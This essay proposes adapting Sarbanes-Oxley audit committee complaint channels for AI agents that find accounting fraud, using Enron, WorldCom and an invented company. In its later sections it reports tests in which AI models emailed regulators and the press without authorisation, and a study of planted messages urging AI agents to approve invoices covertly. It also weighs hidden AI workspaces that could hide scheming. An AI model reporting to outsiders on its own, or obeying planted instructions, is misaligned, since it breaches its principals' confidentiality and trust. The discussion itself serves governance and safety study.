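# Sarbanes-Oxley Audit Committee Complaint Procedures as a Template for AI Escalation

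## What Section 301 created and why it is a candidate model for AI

Congress passed Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US securities law, in 2002 after accounting scandals at several large companies. The section sets the duties and powers of audit committees, the independent directors who oversee a company's financial reporting and its outside auditor. The audit committee of a company listed on a US exchange must have procedures for receiving complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. Companies have run these channels for about two decades. They are relevant to AI because companies now give AI systems access to their books, and a system with that access may find evidence of wrongdoing by the executives who direct its work.

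Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, which chooses and supervises the senior managers. The board does much of this supervision through committees. The U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* defines the audit committee as a body that the board forms from its own members to oversee accounting, financial reporting and the audits of the company's financial statements. If a board forms no such committee, the whole board counts as one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, wrote *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) to put Section 301 into effect. That release describes the committee as a check on the company's financial reporting and as a forum, separate from management, where auditors and others can talk frankly.

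Audit committees existed long before the Act passed in 2002. The SEC had encouraged them since 1940, and the stock exchanges first adopted rules about them in the 1970s. Enron and WorldCom, whose collapses did most to produce the Act, both had one.

### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy company with more than 20,000 employees, was the seventh largest listed corporation in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. It had moved billions of dollars of assets and liabilities into affiliated businesses that did not appear in its accounts, and its chief financial officer ran some of the funds on the other side of these deals. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), found that the directors had plenty of expertise, and the chairman of the audit committee was a former accounting professor.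 But Enron's two top executives usually sat in on the committee's meetings, and its members had almost no contact with the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, between meetings. Enron also paid one member, Lord Wakeham, $72,000 in 2000 for consulting, on top of his pay as a director.

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, about a group of transactions known as the Raptors, which she feared could become an accounting scandal. Enron's directors later told the subcommittee's staff that her concerns had been withheld from them by both management and the outside law firm that management had picked to look into the letter.

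The subcommittee rejected ignorance as an excuse. It listed more than a dozen warning signs over three years that should have worried the board, beginning with an audit committee meeting in February 1999 at which directors heard that Enron's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice. A better channel for employees would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, because the directors also had to be willing to act on what they heard.

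WorldCom, a telecommunications company, comes closer to the situation of a subordinate who knows about wrongdoing. On June 25, 2002, it announced that it had improperly moved $3.852 billion of operating costs into asset accounts, and within a month it was bankrupt. Three directors who had joined the board after the fraud investigated, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) put the false or unsupported entries at more than $9 billion. WorldCom's largest expense was the cost of carrying calls and data over other companies' lines. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had staff record part of that cost as if it were an investment, which lowered the quarter's expenses and raised reported profit. The entries were large round sums, and staff often made them after the quarter had closed, with little or no paperwork.

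Many people in the finance and accounting departments knew of or suspected the improper accounting. Company policy told them to contact their manager, human resources or the legal department. Beresford and colleagues learned of only two complaints about accounting that reached human resources. The company acted on neither, and both employees left soon afterwards. Apparently nobody took such a concern to the internal auditors before April 2002, and some staff thought it pointless because internal audit reported to Sullivan. Employees often said they had kept quiet because they saw no independent outlet for their concerns.

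In May 2002, WorldCom's internal auditors, under Cynthia Cooper, began a review of capital spending. Sullivan asked them to delay it because management had some things to "clean up" first, but they continued. On June 17 the controller, Sullivan's deputy in the scheme, admitted to them that he had no support for the entries. Cooper had already alerted Max Bobbitt, a director. Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait until the following week to tell the audit committee, and Bobbitt refused. The committee met on June 20 and June 24, and the board fired Sullivan. WorldCom disclosed the three-year fraud to the public on June 25, eight days after the controller's admission. This is a single case, and the internal auditors had done the hard work before the committee met. Still, it suggests that the main obstacle at WorldCom was getting the facts to directors who did not depend on the finance chief.

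The Enron scandal prompted the legislation, and the WorldCom scandal pushed it through Congress. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Corporate Accountability* (2002) that the effort seemed to have slowed until the WorldCom scandal broke in late June. The Senate approved its bill 97 to 0 on July 15, as Senator Paul Sarbanes noted in the Congressional Record (2002), and the President signed the final Act on July 30.

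The complaint channel is older than that rush. The Senate Banking Committee voted for the bill on June 18, a week before WorldCom's announcement, and its report, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), credited the anonymous route for employees to an amendment by Senator Debbie Stabenow. The senators therefore seem to have designed the route before the public knew of the fraud that best illustrates the need for it. The evidence about WorldCom's silent employees came out the following year, so it is fairly independent support for the idea.

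### The four features

In Section 301, Congress directed the SEC to make the stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee did not meet the section's requirements. The SEC did this in 2003 with Rule 10A-3. Section 301 also made the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, but four other features matter more for handling complaints.

**Independent members.** Congress required every audit committee member to be a director who takes no consulting, advisory or other fee from the company beyond pay for board service, and who has no affiliation with the company or its subsidiaries. Lord Wakeham's retainer would have disqualified him. Charles Elson, a specialist in corporate governance, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a director with such a fee may fear losing it by objecting too strenuously. The statutory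 test covers only money and affiliation, so it would not have counted the close personal relationships that several of Enron's directors had with Lay. The stock exchanges add their own tests.

Under Section 301, the audit committee must set up procedures for handling accounting complaints, including a confidential and anonymous way for employees to raise concerns. The SEC explained that these procedures are needed because the committee depends on management for much of what it knows. Managers may have little reason to report their own questionable practices, and employees may stay silent for fear of reprisal.

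**Power to hire advisers.** The committee can hire its own lawyers and other experts whenever it thinks it needs them. Part-time directors are unlikely to have all the accounting and legal knowledge needed to assess a serious allegation, and advisers hired by management may have a conflict of interest when the allegation is about management.

The company has to pay the audit committee's advisers. The committee determines the appropriate amount, and Congress set no ceiling on it. The SEC's view was that the committee and its advisers would both be less willing to confront management if management controlled their money.

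Each feature would be weak on its own. A hotline would be of little use if its complaints went to a committee of the chief executive's paid consultants, and an independent committee without a budget might have to rely on the finance department to investigate complaints about its own work.

### The problem an AI system poses

An enterprise AI system is an AI model that a company deploys internally with access to its records and tools. It often works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.

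Such a system combines two positions that WorldCom kept apart. It takes instructions from the people who run a department, as the staff accountants did, and it can read across records that few people ever open together, which the internal auditors had to fight to do. WorldCom's executives hid the fraud largely by restricting access to records. In July 2001 the controller told the employee in charge of the accounting system's security to keep internal audit out of the area that held the corporate adjustments, and the employee complied. Robert Pierson, a director in the operations group, got full access in the spring of 2002 for an unrelated project. He told Beresford and colleagues that within minutes he found entries that "jumped off the page." An AI system that reads the whole ledger as part of its routine work could plausibly find entries like these without being told to look for fraud.

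Suppose an AI system finds an anomaly and traces it to the officer who assigned the task. Reporting it to that officer is usually right, because most anomalies are mistakes that the officer will want to correct. But if the officer is guilty, the report is a warning. Once WorldCom's CFO, Scott Sullivan, knew what the auditors were looking at, he asked for delays and had the controller search for other expenses that could have gone into the asset accounts. He had only days to respond, and an officer with more notice and control over the records could do much more.

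Silence is no better for the company. The system works for the company as a whole, and an officer who falsifies the accounts is acting against the company. If the system completes the reconciliation but omits the finding, it helps the officer and harms the company.

That leaves outsiders, such as a regulator, a journalist or a customer. A message to any of them would breach the company's confidentiality based on an inference that no person had checked. If the inference were wrong, neither the company nor the officer named in the message could take it back.

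Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority or independence than the person who gave the instruction. Usually the next manager up will do, but when the concern is about the chief financial officer or the chief executive, hardly anyone in the company qualifies. Congress equipped the audit committee, which does not answer to those executives, to handle such concerns. The case for borrowing this model for AI is that listed companies already have an audit committee, with a complaint channel, access to lawyers and a budget.

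Section 301 is only a candidate model because Congress created its anonymous route for employees with jobs to lose, and software has neither a job nor the legal status of an employee. An AI system could also produce far more reports than a workforce does, and a committee of part-time directors would have to review them. Directors may also do little with the reports they receive, as Enron's directors did despite many warnings.

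### An invented example: Harrow

Harrow, an invented company, is a listed manufacturer with 20,000 employees. Its finance department uses an AI agent to reconcile receivables, checking what customers owe against invoices, contracts, shipping records and payments. The agent finds $38 million of year-end sales with side letters, which are separate agreements that change the terms of the main contract. These letters allow the customers to return the goods. The records indicate that accounting staff booked the sales on the chief financial officer's instruction.

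The right of return matters because a customer who can send everything back may not have made a firm purchase. Some or all of the $38 million may not belong in that quarter's revenue, depending on the terms and on how many returns Harrow should have expected. The sales equal about 32% of Harrow's $120 million pre-tax income for the quarter. The overstatement of profit would probably be smaller, because reversing a sale also reverses the cost of the goods, but it could still be large enough to mislead investors.

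There may be an innocent explanation. The finance department may have set aside a reserve for returns in an account the agent cannot access, or the outside auditor may have seen the letters and agreed with the accounting treatment. The agent cannot tell from the records it has. The chief financial officer is best placed to explain, but also has the most to hide if the explanation is not innocent.

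To get this finding to its audit committee, Harrow would first have to establish what Rule 10A-3 requires, what it leaves open, and whether it covers a report from an AI system at all. It would then need a rule for when the agent should file a report, which depends partly on how AI models behave when they find wrongdoing, and an outside hotline provider to receive the reports. Next, Harrow would have to protect the reporter's identity, sort reports by severity, decide which ones reach the board, and decide how much of the sorting and summarising to hand to machine learning. For reports that warrant an investigation, the committee would need lawyers whom management did not choose. The route to the SEC would have to stay open throughout. Harrow would also have to test whether the channel works before anyone could judge how far procedures designed for human complaints work for AI.

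## What Rule 10A-3 requires, what it leaves open and whether it covers an AI's report

The complaint requirement in Rule 10A-3 is a single sentence, paragraph (b)(3). The text now in force, *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each audit committee to establish procedures for "the receipt, retention, and treatment of complaints received by the listed issuer" (the listed company) about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. It also requires procedures for the "confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. Internal accounting controls are the checks a company uses to make sure that staff authorise transactions properly and record them correctly, such as matching each invoice to a delivery.

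The two requirements differ in ways that matter for AI. The complaints requirement doesn't limit who can complain, and it applies once a complaint reaches the company. A customer's letter to the sales department about a strange side agreement would count, and the committee's procedures should ensure that sales passes it on. The anonymous route is only for employees. It covers "concerns", presumably a looser word than "complaints", and omits internal accounting controls, though an employee worried about a control will usually be worried about the accounting too.

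The committee, not management, must establish the procedures, but the SEC set no deadline for reading a complaint, no period for keeping it and no duty to answer the person who sent it. The rule defines terms such as "affiliate" and "executive officer" but not "complaint", "concern", "employee" or "treatment". Two years after the SEC adopted the rule, Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the Act, nor the rules, nor the extensive commentary on them covered what a committee must do with a complaint after receiving it.

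### Why the SEC prescribed no procedures

The SEC left these gaps on purpose. Its January 2003 proposal repeated Congress's sentence almost word for word, and public commenters on the complaints paragraph disagreed about whether to add anything. By the SEC's count, a minority favoured compulsory procedures, mainly consultants and hotline companies, along with some investors such as the California public employees' pension fund and the Teamsters union. A larger group, including the big accounting firms, several bar associations and Nasdaq, wanted each committee to decide for itself.

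The SEC sided with the larger group. It reasoned that a very small listed company with few employees might need quite different procedures from a multinational with thousands of employees in many jurisdictions, so a "one-size-fits-all" approach would be wrong. It expected each committee to work out what suited its own company.

Some of the criticism came from companies that sold hotline services. The Network (2003) asked the SEC to make companies outsource the receipt of complaints and to have reports about accounting sent straight to the audit committee. The SEC nevertheless listed it among the supporters of flexibility, possibly because its letter did not ask for a compulsory telephone hotline. The HR Hotline (2003) wanted a strong official preference for outside systems and a safe harbour (legal protection) for committees that used them.

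Confidential Communications Services (2003) had less to gain, since it had already left the hotline business. Its officers agreed that the SEC should not dictate methods, but they wanted it to define results: what makes a report anonymous, which communications count as complaints, who is an employee and what the treatment of complaints includes. Without definitions, they argued, companies could not know whether they had complied, and plaintiffs' lawyers would supply them through litigation.

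David Fischer, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, raised the most damaging objection in a one-paragraph email (Fischer, 2003). He read the proposal as allowing a committee to accept anonymous reports and "treat" them by forwarding them to management, to discard any report too vague to investigate, and to decide that employees who gave their names had waived confidentiality. Fischer suggested requiring procedures that give "reasonable assurance" that the company can investigate and resolve complaints without revealing the employee's identity to management. The SEC did not add this or anything like it, so a committee could still read the rule as Fischer did.

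The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2003), by contrast, thought the proposal went too far. It feared that vendors, customers and disgruntled employees would overwhelm the audit committee with frivolous complaints, and that every employment dispute would end up before the committee. It wanted to limit the channel to employees in financial reporting, whom it considered most likely to have a legitimate accounting concern. It accepted that others might have one too, but thought the benefit of hearing from them did not justify the extra burden on directors. It also asked the SEC to let committees read summaries instead of the complaints, and to let company officers receive complaints on the committee's behalf.

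The SEC refused to limit the channel to finance staff, noting that the statute contained no such limit. The WorldCom case supports that decision, since Robert Pierson, who spotted the false entries, worked in operations. The rule neither forbids nor expressly allows the use of summaries or having company officers receive complaints, so in practice the committee decides both.

Flexibility was probably the right choice for companies that want the channel to work, but it sets almost no minimum standard for those that don't. It also makes it easier to cover AI, because a committee can add AI systems to its procedures without anyone's permission. Sullivan & Cromwell's worry about volume deserves more weight here than it did in 2003, because a badly configured AI agent could write to an audit committee every hour, far more often than vendors and customers are likely to.

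### Who must comply, and what happens if they don't

Rule 10A-3 applies to companies through the exchanges' listing standards, the conditions a company must meet for its securities to trade there. The exchanges had to submit their standards by July 15, 2003, and most listed companies had to comply by their first annual shareholders' meeting after January 15, 2004, or by October 31, 2004, whichever came first. An exchange can adopt the rule simply by requiring its companies to comply with it. It can also set stricter requirements than the SEC's, but not looser ones, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Listing Standards for Audit Committees*. Harrow would therefore have to read its own exchange's rules as well.

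Commenters estimated that the rule affects about 7,250 companies. It has no exemption for small companies, and it covers companies that list only bonds. It does not cover companies that file reports with the SEC but have no listed securities, or companies whose shares trade only through over-the-counter quotation services. A private company can give AI agents the same access to its books as Harrow does without being required to have any of these procedures.

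Most exemptions are for entities without an ordinary board, such as issuers of asset-backed securities, unit investment trusts and other passive trusts. Foreign governments are also exempt, as are many subsidiaries that list only debt and have a parent that already complies. A foreign company may use a separate board of auditors instead of an audit committee if its home country's law or listing rules provide for one, but that board must still have complaint procedures as far as local law permits.

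Newly public companies get a temporary exemption that matters more for reports about executives. For 90 days after the company's registration takes effect, all but one member of the audit committee may fail the SEC's independence test, and a minority may fail it for up to a year. The Code of Federal Regulations has no matching grace period for complaint procedures. During those 90 days, a company could therefore have a working complaint channel that leads to a committee on which most members take consulting fees from management, unless its exchange has stricter rules.

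The penalty for breaking the rule is delisting, which a committee of the American Bar Association (2003) called a drastic measure. Delisting hurts shareholders, who lose the main market for their shares, and it releases the company from the audit committee standards it had failed to meet. The ABA committee asked for due process, realistic chances to fix a breach and milder penalties to try first.

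Congress required that companies get an opportunity to cure defects. The SEC thought the exchanges' existing procedures would generally be enough, since they gave a company notice, a hearing and an appeal before delisting. Some commenters wanted a fixed cure period of 30 or 90 days, but the SEC let each exchange set the length. A company must notify its exchange promptly after an executive officer becomes aware of any material noncompliance. The SEC decided against making companies confirm their compliance periodically, although two exchanges said they already required this or planned to.

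This makes enforcement of the complaints paragraph weak. A committee with no procedures is clearly in breach, but one whose procedures send every report to the chief financial officer has arguably complied. The duty to alert the exchange begins only when an executive officer knows of a problem. Harrow is therefore unlikely to lose its listing over how it handles reports from an AI agent, and the committee's main reason to handle them well would be its own wish to hear about fraud early.

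### Is an AI's report a complaint?

Both answers below are interpretations based on the rule's text and the SEC's explanation of it. The SEC was thinking about people when it adopted the rule in 2003.

The question is easier to answer for the anonymous route, because the SEC wrote that although the requirements generally include complaints "regardless of source", the confidential, anonymous part is directed to employees. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers told the SEC that investment companies rarely have employees, and suggested opening the route to the staff of outside firms that help prepare their financial statements. The SEC only encouraged the exchanges to consider this. If it was doubtful that a contractor's staff were covered, software surely is not. Harrow may let its agent use the same web form as its employees, but the rule does not require this.

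It is harder to say whether the agent's report is a complaint that Harrow has received. The best argument that it is rests on the phrase "regardless of source" and on the SEC's stated purpose for the procedures, which was to alert the committee to potential problems before they have serious consequences. The agent's report on the side letters is the kind of alert the SEC described, and its value to the directors does not depend on who or what wrote it.

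Confidential Communications Services argued that if a channel is truly anonymous, the committee cannot tell whether a report came from an employee or somebody else, so it cannot sensibly apply different procedures to each. The firm proposed treating any communication on the listed subjects as a complaint, whether its source was "known, presumed, or unknown". The SEC never adopted that as a definition. But the argument also applies well to AI reports, and a committee that followed the proposal would treat an unsigned report from Harrow's agent like any other.

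The argument against coverage starts from ordinary English, in which a complaint is something a company receives from a person. Harrow's agent is part of Harrow's own systems. Reconciling receivables is an internal accounting control, and the agent's findings are its output. Accounting software has flagged mismatched invoices and missing approvals for decades, and it would be odd to call each flag a complaint. If the agent's report is a complaint, it is hard to see why each of the 400 unmatched payments on last night's list is not one too.

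Another objection is that calling the agent's output a complaint is unfair, because it makes an unchecked inference look like an accusation against a named officer. This seems to me the weaker objection. The rule only requires the company to receive, keep and treat a complaint, and treating it can mean finding within a day that the outside auditor had already approved the accounting.

A report produced by a control may also be a complaint. Confidential Communications Services wanted auditors and the SEC to regard the anonymous channel as one of the company's internal accounting controls. On that view, every hotline report is both a product of the control system and a complaint. A complaint may also be about "internal accounting controls", so a message that an executive has overridden a control easily fits the text if a person sends it.

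One way around this is to have a person send the report. If an accountant at Harrow reads the agent's finding and passes it on, the finding is clearly an employee's concern, and the accountant may stay anonymous. But the company then relies on someone in the finance department to report the head of that department, which is what failed at WorldCom.

The choice of reading affects retention. If the report is a complaint, the committee's procedures must cover how Harrow keeps it, though the rule sets no period. Confidential Communications Services suggested seven years from the date the company closes the matter, to match the period the SEC had recently set for auditors' records. For an AI-raised concern, Harrow would be wise to also keep the records the agent read and a log of its steps, because the report will be hard to assess later if the underlying files have changed. If the report is only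 a product of the controls, paragraph (b)(3) does not affect how long Harrow keeps it. Other law still might, since the SEC noted that Rule 10A-3 was not meant to displace federal or state requirements on receiving and keeping records.

Complaints and control exceptions differ more in how they are handled. The committee's procedures determine where a complaint goes, and the finance department may close it only if the committee has authorized it to do so. An exception from a control goes to the people who run the control, who at Harrow report to the chief financial officer, whose instruction is in question. The committee would then hear of the side letters only if management or one of the auditors chose to raise them.

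I think the complaint reading fits the rule's purpose better and the control reading fits its language better, but the example of the 400 unmatched payments persuades me that neither can be right for everything an agent produces. A sensible line would treat an output as a control exception if it reports that two records disagree, and as a complaint if it reports that somebody may have misstated the accounts or overridden a control. This is a design proposal, and a committee can adopt it without settling the legal question because the SEC left the procedures to committees. Treating too many outputs as complaints would give the committee more to read, while treating too few that way could leave the chief financial officer handling a report about himself.

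### What the subject matter leaves out

The complaints paragraph covers only accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. An AI agent with wide access to a company's records could also come across bribery, unsafe products or misuse of personal data, which the paragraph does not list.

The boundary is blurry, and the rule covers some serious misconduct only through its bookkeeping and misses some altogether. If a Harrow sales manager bribes a foreign official and somebody books the payment as a consulting fee, the false entry is an accounting matter even though the bribe is not. Falsified product safety tests are outside the list, at least until Harrow should have set money aside for the likely claims. Misuse of customers' personal data may never affect the accounts in a way a reporter could point to.

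Companies can broaden their complaint channels by policy. One company's policy, collected by the corporate data site WikiRate, adds disclosure, fraud and unethical business practices to the subjects in the rule and accepts reports from third parties as well as employees. Broad channels existed before the rule. In 2003 The Network already took reports of theft, discrimination, harassment and workplace violence for more than 1,000 companies. The HR Hotline ran a single system for fraud and discrimination so that people did not have to work out which channel to use.

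That last point is stronger for AI. An agent that finds a suspicious payment should not have to decide whether it is a bribe, a bookkeeping error or both before it knows where to send the report. A single channel that takes all reports and sorts them afterward avoids the problem. It also brings back the burden on directors that Sullivan & Cromwell warned about, but the audit committee need not read every report, because its duty under the rule covers only the accounting ones. The committee would also have good reason to read any report that implicates a senior officer, whatever the subject, since the case for going around management is the same whether the officer has falsified revenue or hidden a safety test.

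The WikiRate policy also shows how a broad reporting channel can depend on one person. Reports may go to The Network, the chairman of the audit committee or the director of the company's Business Risk Group, and that director coordinates the company's response. If the director answers to the chief financial officer, the director has a conflict of interest in handling reports about that officer, and widening the list of subjects the channel covers would not fix it.

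### The choices left to Harrow's committee

The committee must decide whether to use an outside hotline provider. FindLaw's *Sarbanes-Oxley "Hotline" Procedures* stressed that the SEC had not recommended one. It warned that a company using one might lose attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with its lawyers confidential, for key parts of the complaint process, and that the provider might respond to a subpoena differently from the company. However, a provider would give Harrow a reporting channel that its managers do not run. The answers below are suggestions for Harrow, and another committee could reasonably choose differently on most of them.

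| What the rule leaves open | Harrow's answer |
|---|---|
| Does an AI's output count as a complaint? | Yes, if it suggests that someone misstated the accounts or overrode a control. Finance keeps the routine mismatches. |
| Who else may report? | Employees, contractors, suppliers and customers. All of them may stay anonymous. |
| Which subjects does the channel accept? | Accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, plus bribery, product safety and misuse of data. |
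| Who receives reports first? | An outside provider, which sends any report about a senior officer to the committee's chair and the rest to the compliance department. |
| Does the committee read originals or summaries? | Originals for reports about senior officers and serious accounting matters. Quarterly summaries for the rest. |
| What does the company keep, and for how long? | The report, the records the agent read, the log of its steps and the outcome, for seven years after closing. |
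| What is the least that treatment can mean? | A reviewer looks for missing facts before dismissing a vague report, and writes down the reasons for the decision. |
| Who may not take part? | Anyone the report names, and anyone who works for that person. |

For the $38 million of side letters, the choice of subjects hardly matters, because revenue is central to accounting, but the choice of first recipient matters a great deal. Under these answers, the report goes to the committee's chair, and the chief financial officer learns of it when the committee decides to ask for an explanation. If Harrow had instead named its controller, who works for the chief financial officer, to receive and coordinate all complaints, it would still have procedures for receipt, retention and treatment, but the chief financial officer could learn of the report the same afternoon.

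## Deciding when an AI system should file a report

Harrow's committee has decided who will receive a report about a senior officer, but its agent still needs a rule for when to send one. The rule has to cover which findings count, how far the agent may look beyond its task, how strong the evidence must be, whether the person who set the task is told, and whether the agent keeps working. Rule 10A-3 covers none of this, so guidance has to come from tests of AI models, AI developers' policies, researchers' proposals, and legal standards written for people.

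### How models behave without a rule

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests of a model. One widely discussed result was that in some tests the model responded to evidence of wrongdoing by contacting outsiders. Petraeus's *Do AI agents need a speak up culture too?* describes a simulation in which Claude skipped the compliance department, wrote to regulators and copied in the press. Willison's *t3dotgg/SnitchBench* notes that the model might do this if someone told it to "take initiative" in enforcing its values and showed it evidence of malfeasance. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* attributes most of the outrage to people misunderstanding those conditions.

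Claude was not unusual. Theo Browne, a software developer, built SnitchBench to test other models in the same position. Dubach also recounts an experiment in which Willison gave models evidence of fraud and an email tool and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it. Such tests invite a report because they give a model incriminating documents, a way to send email, and little else to do. They show that models can write to outsiders, but give little idea of how often one would do so during a month of reconciling invoices.

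Anthropic kept testing later models for the behaviour. *AIs as Whistleblowers* (2026), an essay that proposes reporting channels for AI systems, quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.7. In those tests, the model reported wrongdoing only when working inside an organisation that was deliberately hiding serious harm. Anthropic called this unintended and repeated its advice not to deploy these models where they would both have powerful tools and see what looks like evidence of grave institutional wrongdoing.

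Harrow's agent nearly fits that description. If Harrow followed the advice literally, it could hardly give an agent access to its ledger, because any large ledger may contain something that looks like fraud. A more practical reading is to limit the agent's tools. An agent that can read the accounts but can send messages only to its own task list and the complaint channel cannot write to a newspaper.

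The more recent system cards include a regular measurement of whistleblowing, which Anthropic defines as unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing. Anthropic groups it with other concerning behaviour, such as contacting third parties without permission. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, an investigator model ran about 4,100 test sessions, playing the users and often the tools. A judge model then scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including whistleblowing. Two months earlier, in about 3,200 sessions with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that its whistleblowing score was either lower than those of earlier models or within the margin of error.

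These scores are averages over every session, including the many that contain nothing to report, and Anthropic cautions that they are useful mainly for comparing models. Harrow could not use them to estimate the chance that its agent would report a side letter. The definition matters more to Harrow than the scores. A message sent through a channel the company has told the agent to use is neither unprompted nor a leak, so Anthropic's measure does not penalize it. Training a model not to leak could still make it slower to use an approved channel, and Harrow would have to test for that itself.

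### What one sentence of instruction changes

The best evidence on how instructions affect reporting comes from a test of a simpler kind of report, in which a model tells its own user about something suspicious. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on small office tasks: checking an inventory count, a reservation, a file's privacy and an invoice's approval status. The web page with the answer usually carried a message addressed to another AI. Some messages were harmless, but others asked for misconduct, such as approving the invoice without permission and concealing the approval. In half of the sessions, the researchers added one sentence to the task: "Tell me if you encounter messages addressed to other AI agents."

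Without that sentence, the models told the user about a harmful message to another AI in 16 of 128 sessions where the message was in plain English. A looser count, which included any mention of an incoming message, was 36. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 29 of those 36 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for none. With the sentence, the models reported the message in 127 of 128 sessions.

The researchers also hid the messages in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Reports of harmful coded messages rose from 0 to 70 of 128 when the sentence was present. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0 of 32 to 32 of 32. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 4 of 32, but the provider's filters had cut off most of its coded sessions, so that figure is weak evidence of its willingness to report.

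In eleven plain-English sessions, a model worked out what the message meant but did not mention it, so an agent's silence is weak evidence that it found nothing.

Guey and colleagues did not test whether a model would report to someone above its user, and a message addressed to another AI is much easier to recognise than a misstated sale. Even so, the gap between 16 and 127 suggests that Harrow should not rely on its agent's default tendencies. The instruction to report also needs careful wording. The same sentence led to reports of 116 of 128 harmless plain-English messages, up from 2, because it asked for every message and not only the bad ones. An instruction to report "anything unusual in the accounts" would probably also send the committee far too many harmless items.

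### What the developers allow

Anthropic trains its AI model Claude to follow a published constitution, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from it. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asked Claude to rule out, for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes would be harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Anthropic conceded that an exemplary human professional might sometimes act differently. It still allowed Claude to raise concerns through a channel designated by someone with the proper authority.

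OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. The late 2025 versions barred models from taking up certain goals on their own, including acting as an enforcer of law or morality, with whistleblowing as an example. Under the Model Spec, models should also control and disclose the side effects of their own actions, such as deleting a user's files. *AIs as Whistleblowers* separates this duty from whistleblowing, which is about what others have done.

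Neither policy seems to prevent Harrow from instructing its agent to file reports. Both are meant to stop a model from deciding on its own to report wrongdoing, and at Harrow the instruction would come from the company. It helps if the board has clearly authorized that instruction, since the finance department may also give the agent orders, including one that conflicts with it.

### A draft rule for AI companies

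*AIs as Whistleblowers* makes the most developed proposal, focusing on AI companies, where AI agents increasingly do the research and engineering. It argues that as this happens, employees may lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot misconduct, while the agents read the files and messages that contain the evidence. The agents would report what they come across while doing other work, rather than being assigned to investigate.

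Under the draft instruction, the assistant should use the company's whistleblowing channels "as appropriate" for conduct listed in the whistleblowing policy, such as breaches of security or safety policy, theft, and sabotage of research. This applies whether the user, another person or another AI is responsible. In deciding whether to investigate and report, the assistant should consider how likely and how severe the misconduct is, and whether the assistant lacks context that only a human employee might have. It should also consider whether it can investigate without alerting the wrongdoer, and how much time that would take from the user's task.

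A separate list covers telling the user. The assistant should consider whether the user is the source of the problem, might accidentally tip off the wrongdoer, or has context the assistant needs.

In the first of two worked examples, an assistant that monitors AI use across the company sees that someone has removed three cases from a safety test, with the comment "remove flaky tests". This could be sabotage, but reporting it immediately would be wrong. The assistant checks the history of the change and finds that two senior engineers approved it, that an earlier ticket describes the removed cases as unreliable, and that better versions have replaced them. It files nothing and keeps a note in case the user asks.

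In the second case, the assistant reads earlier conversations for background and finds that the user has asked it to leave a known test failure out of an incident report, soften a public description of dangerous model behaviour, and prepare talking points for an outside audit that contradict the company's own data. The assistant does not tell the user what it found. It finishes the current task if the task is legitimate, and records the evidence in a workspace that reviewers and monitoring systems can open but the user cannot.

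In the first case, the assistant already had access to everything it needed, and a few minutes of reading explained what had looked suspicious. In the second, each request might have had an excuse, but the user would have had difficulty explaining the pattern formed by all three. The draft lists things to consider but sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so two models could apply it faithfully and disagree about the same ledger.

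### Objections to the proposal

The author raises most of the objections. The most practical is that AI systems may have less context than employees and be worse at judging how likely they are to be right, so they could bury good reports under false ones. The author replies that developers have never tried to train models to do this well, and that reviewers can give the reports little weight until tests establish how reliable they are. That plan is reasonable, but a company that starts today will get reports of unknown quality. Until the tests are done, Harrow's best protection is to treat a report as a reason to look at records, and never as grounds for action against a person.

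A harder objection to answer is that people who know their software may report them could become guarded with it, and so could customers. When Kulveit suggested on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that AI assistants should have a line back to their developers, a commenter compared such an assistant to an expensive consultant who puts a tape recorder on the table. The comparison is weaker for a company's own internal channel, because the report stays inside the company that owns the records. Kulveit aims only for AI whistleblowers that are no worse than human ones. Publishing the rule for when the AI files a report to all staff would help more than that assurance, since people tend to fear an unknown trigger more than a known one.

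The channel can also be misused. A company could quietly sabotage it, and an employee could plant false evidence to ruin a colleague. The author names these dangers but offers little remedy. At Harrow, a forged side letter could lead the agent to report an innocent finance chief. In the study by Guey and colleagues, planted instructions led to harmful outcomes in only 6 of 512 sessions, but a forged letter contains no instruction for a model to resist, so the defence is for someone to check it with the customer.

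An AI system could use the secret workspace for scheming, so the author proposes hiding the AI's notes from users but never from the systems that monitor it. The author also argues that an AI that stays within its existing permissions adds little to the loss of privacy, because AI companies already plan to monitor their staff far more extensively. That argument does not apply well to a manufacturer, which may have no such plans.

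### How far the agent may look

An agent that reports a side letter as soon as it sees one will often be wrong, but a full investigation may alert the people involved or damage the evidence. The case of the removed tests suggests a workable limit, which is to let the agent look for an innocent explanation only in records its task already gives it access to.

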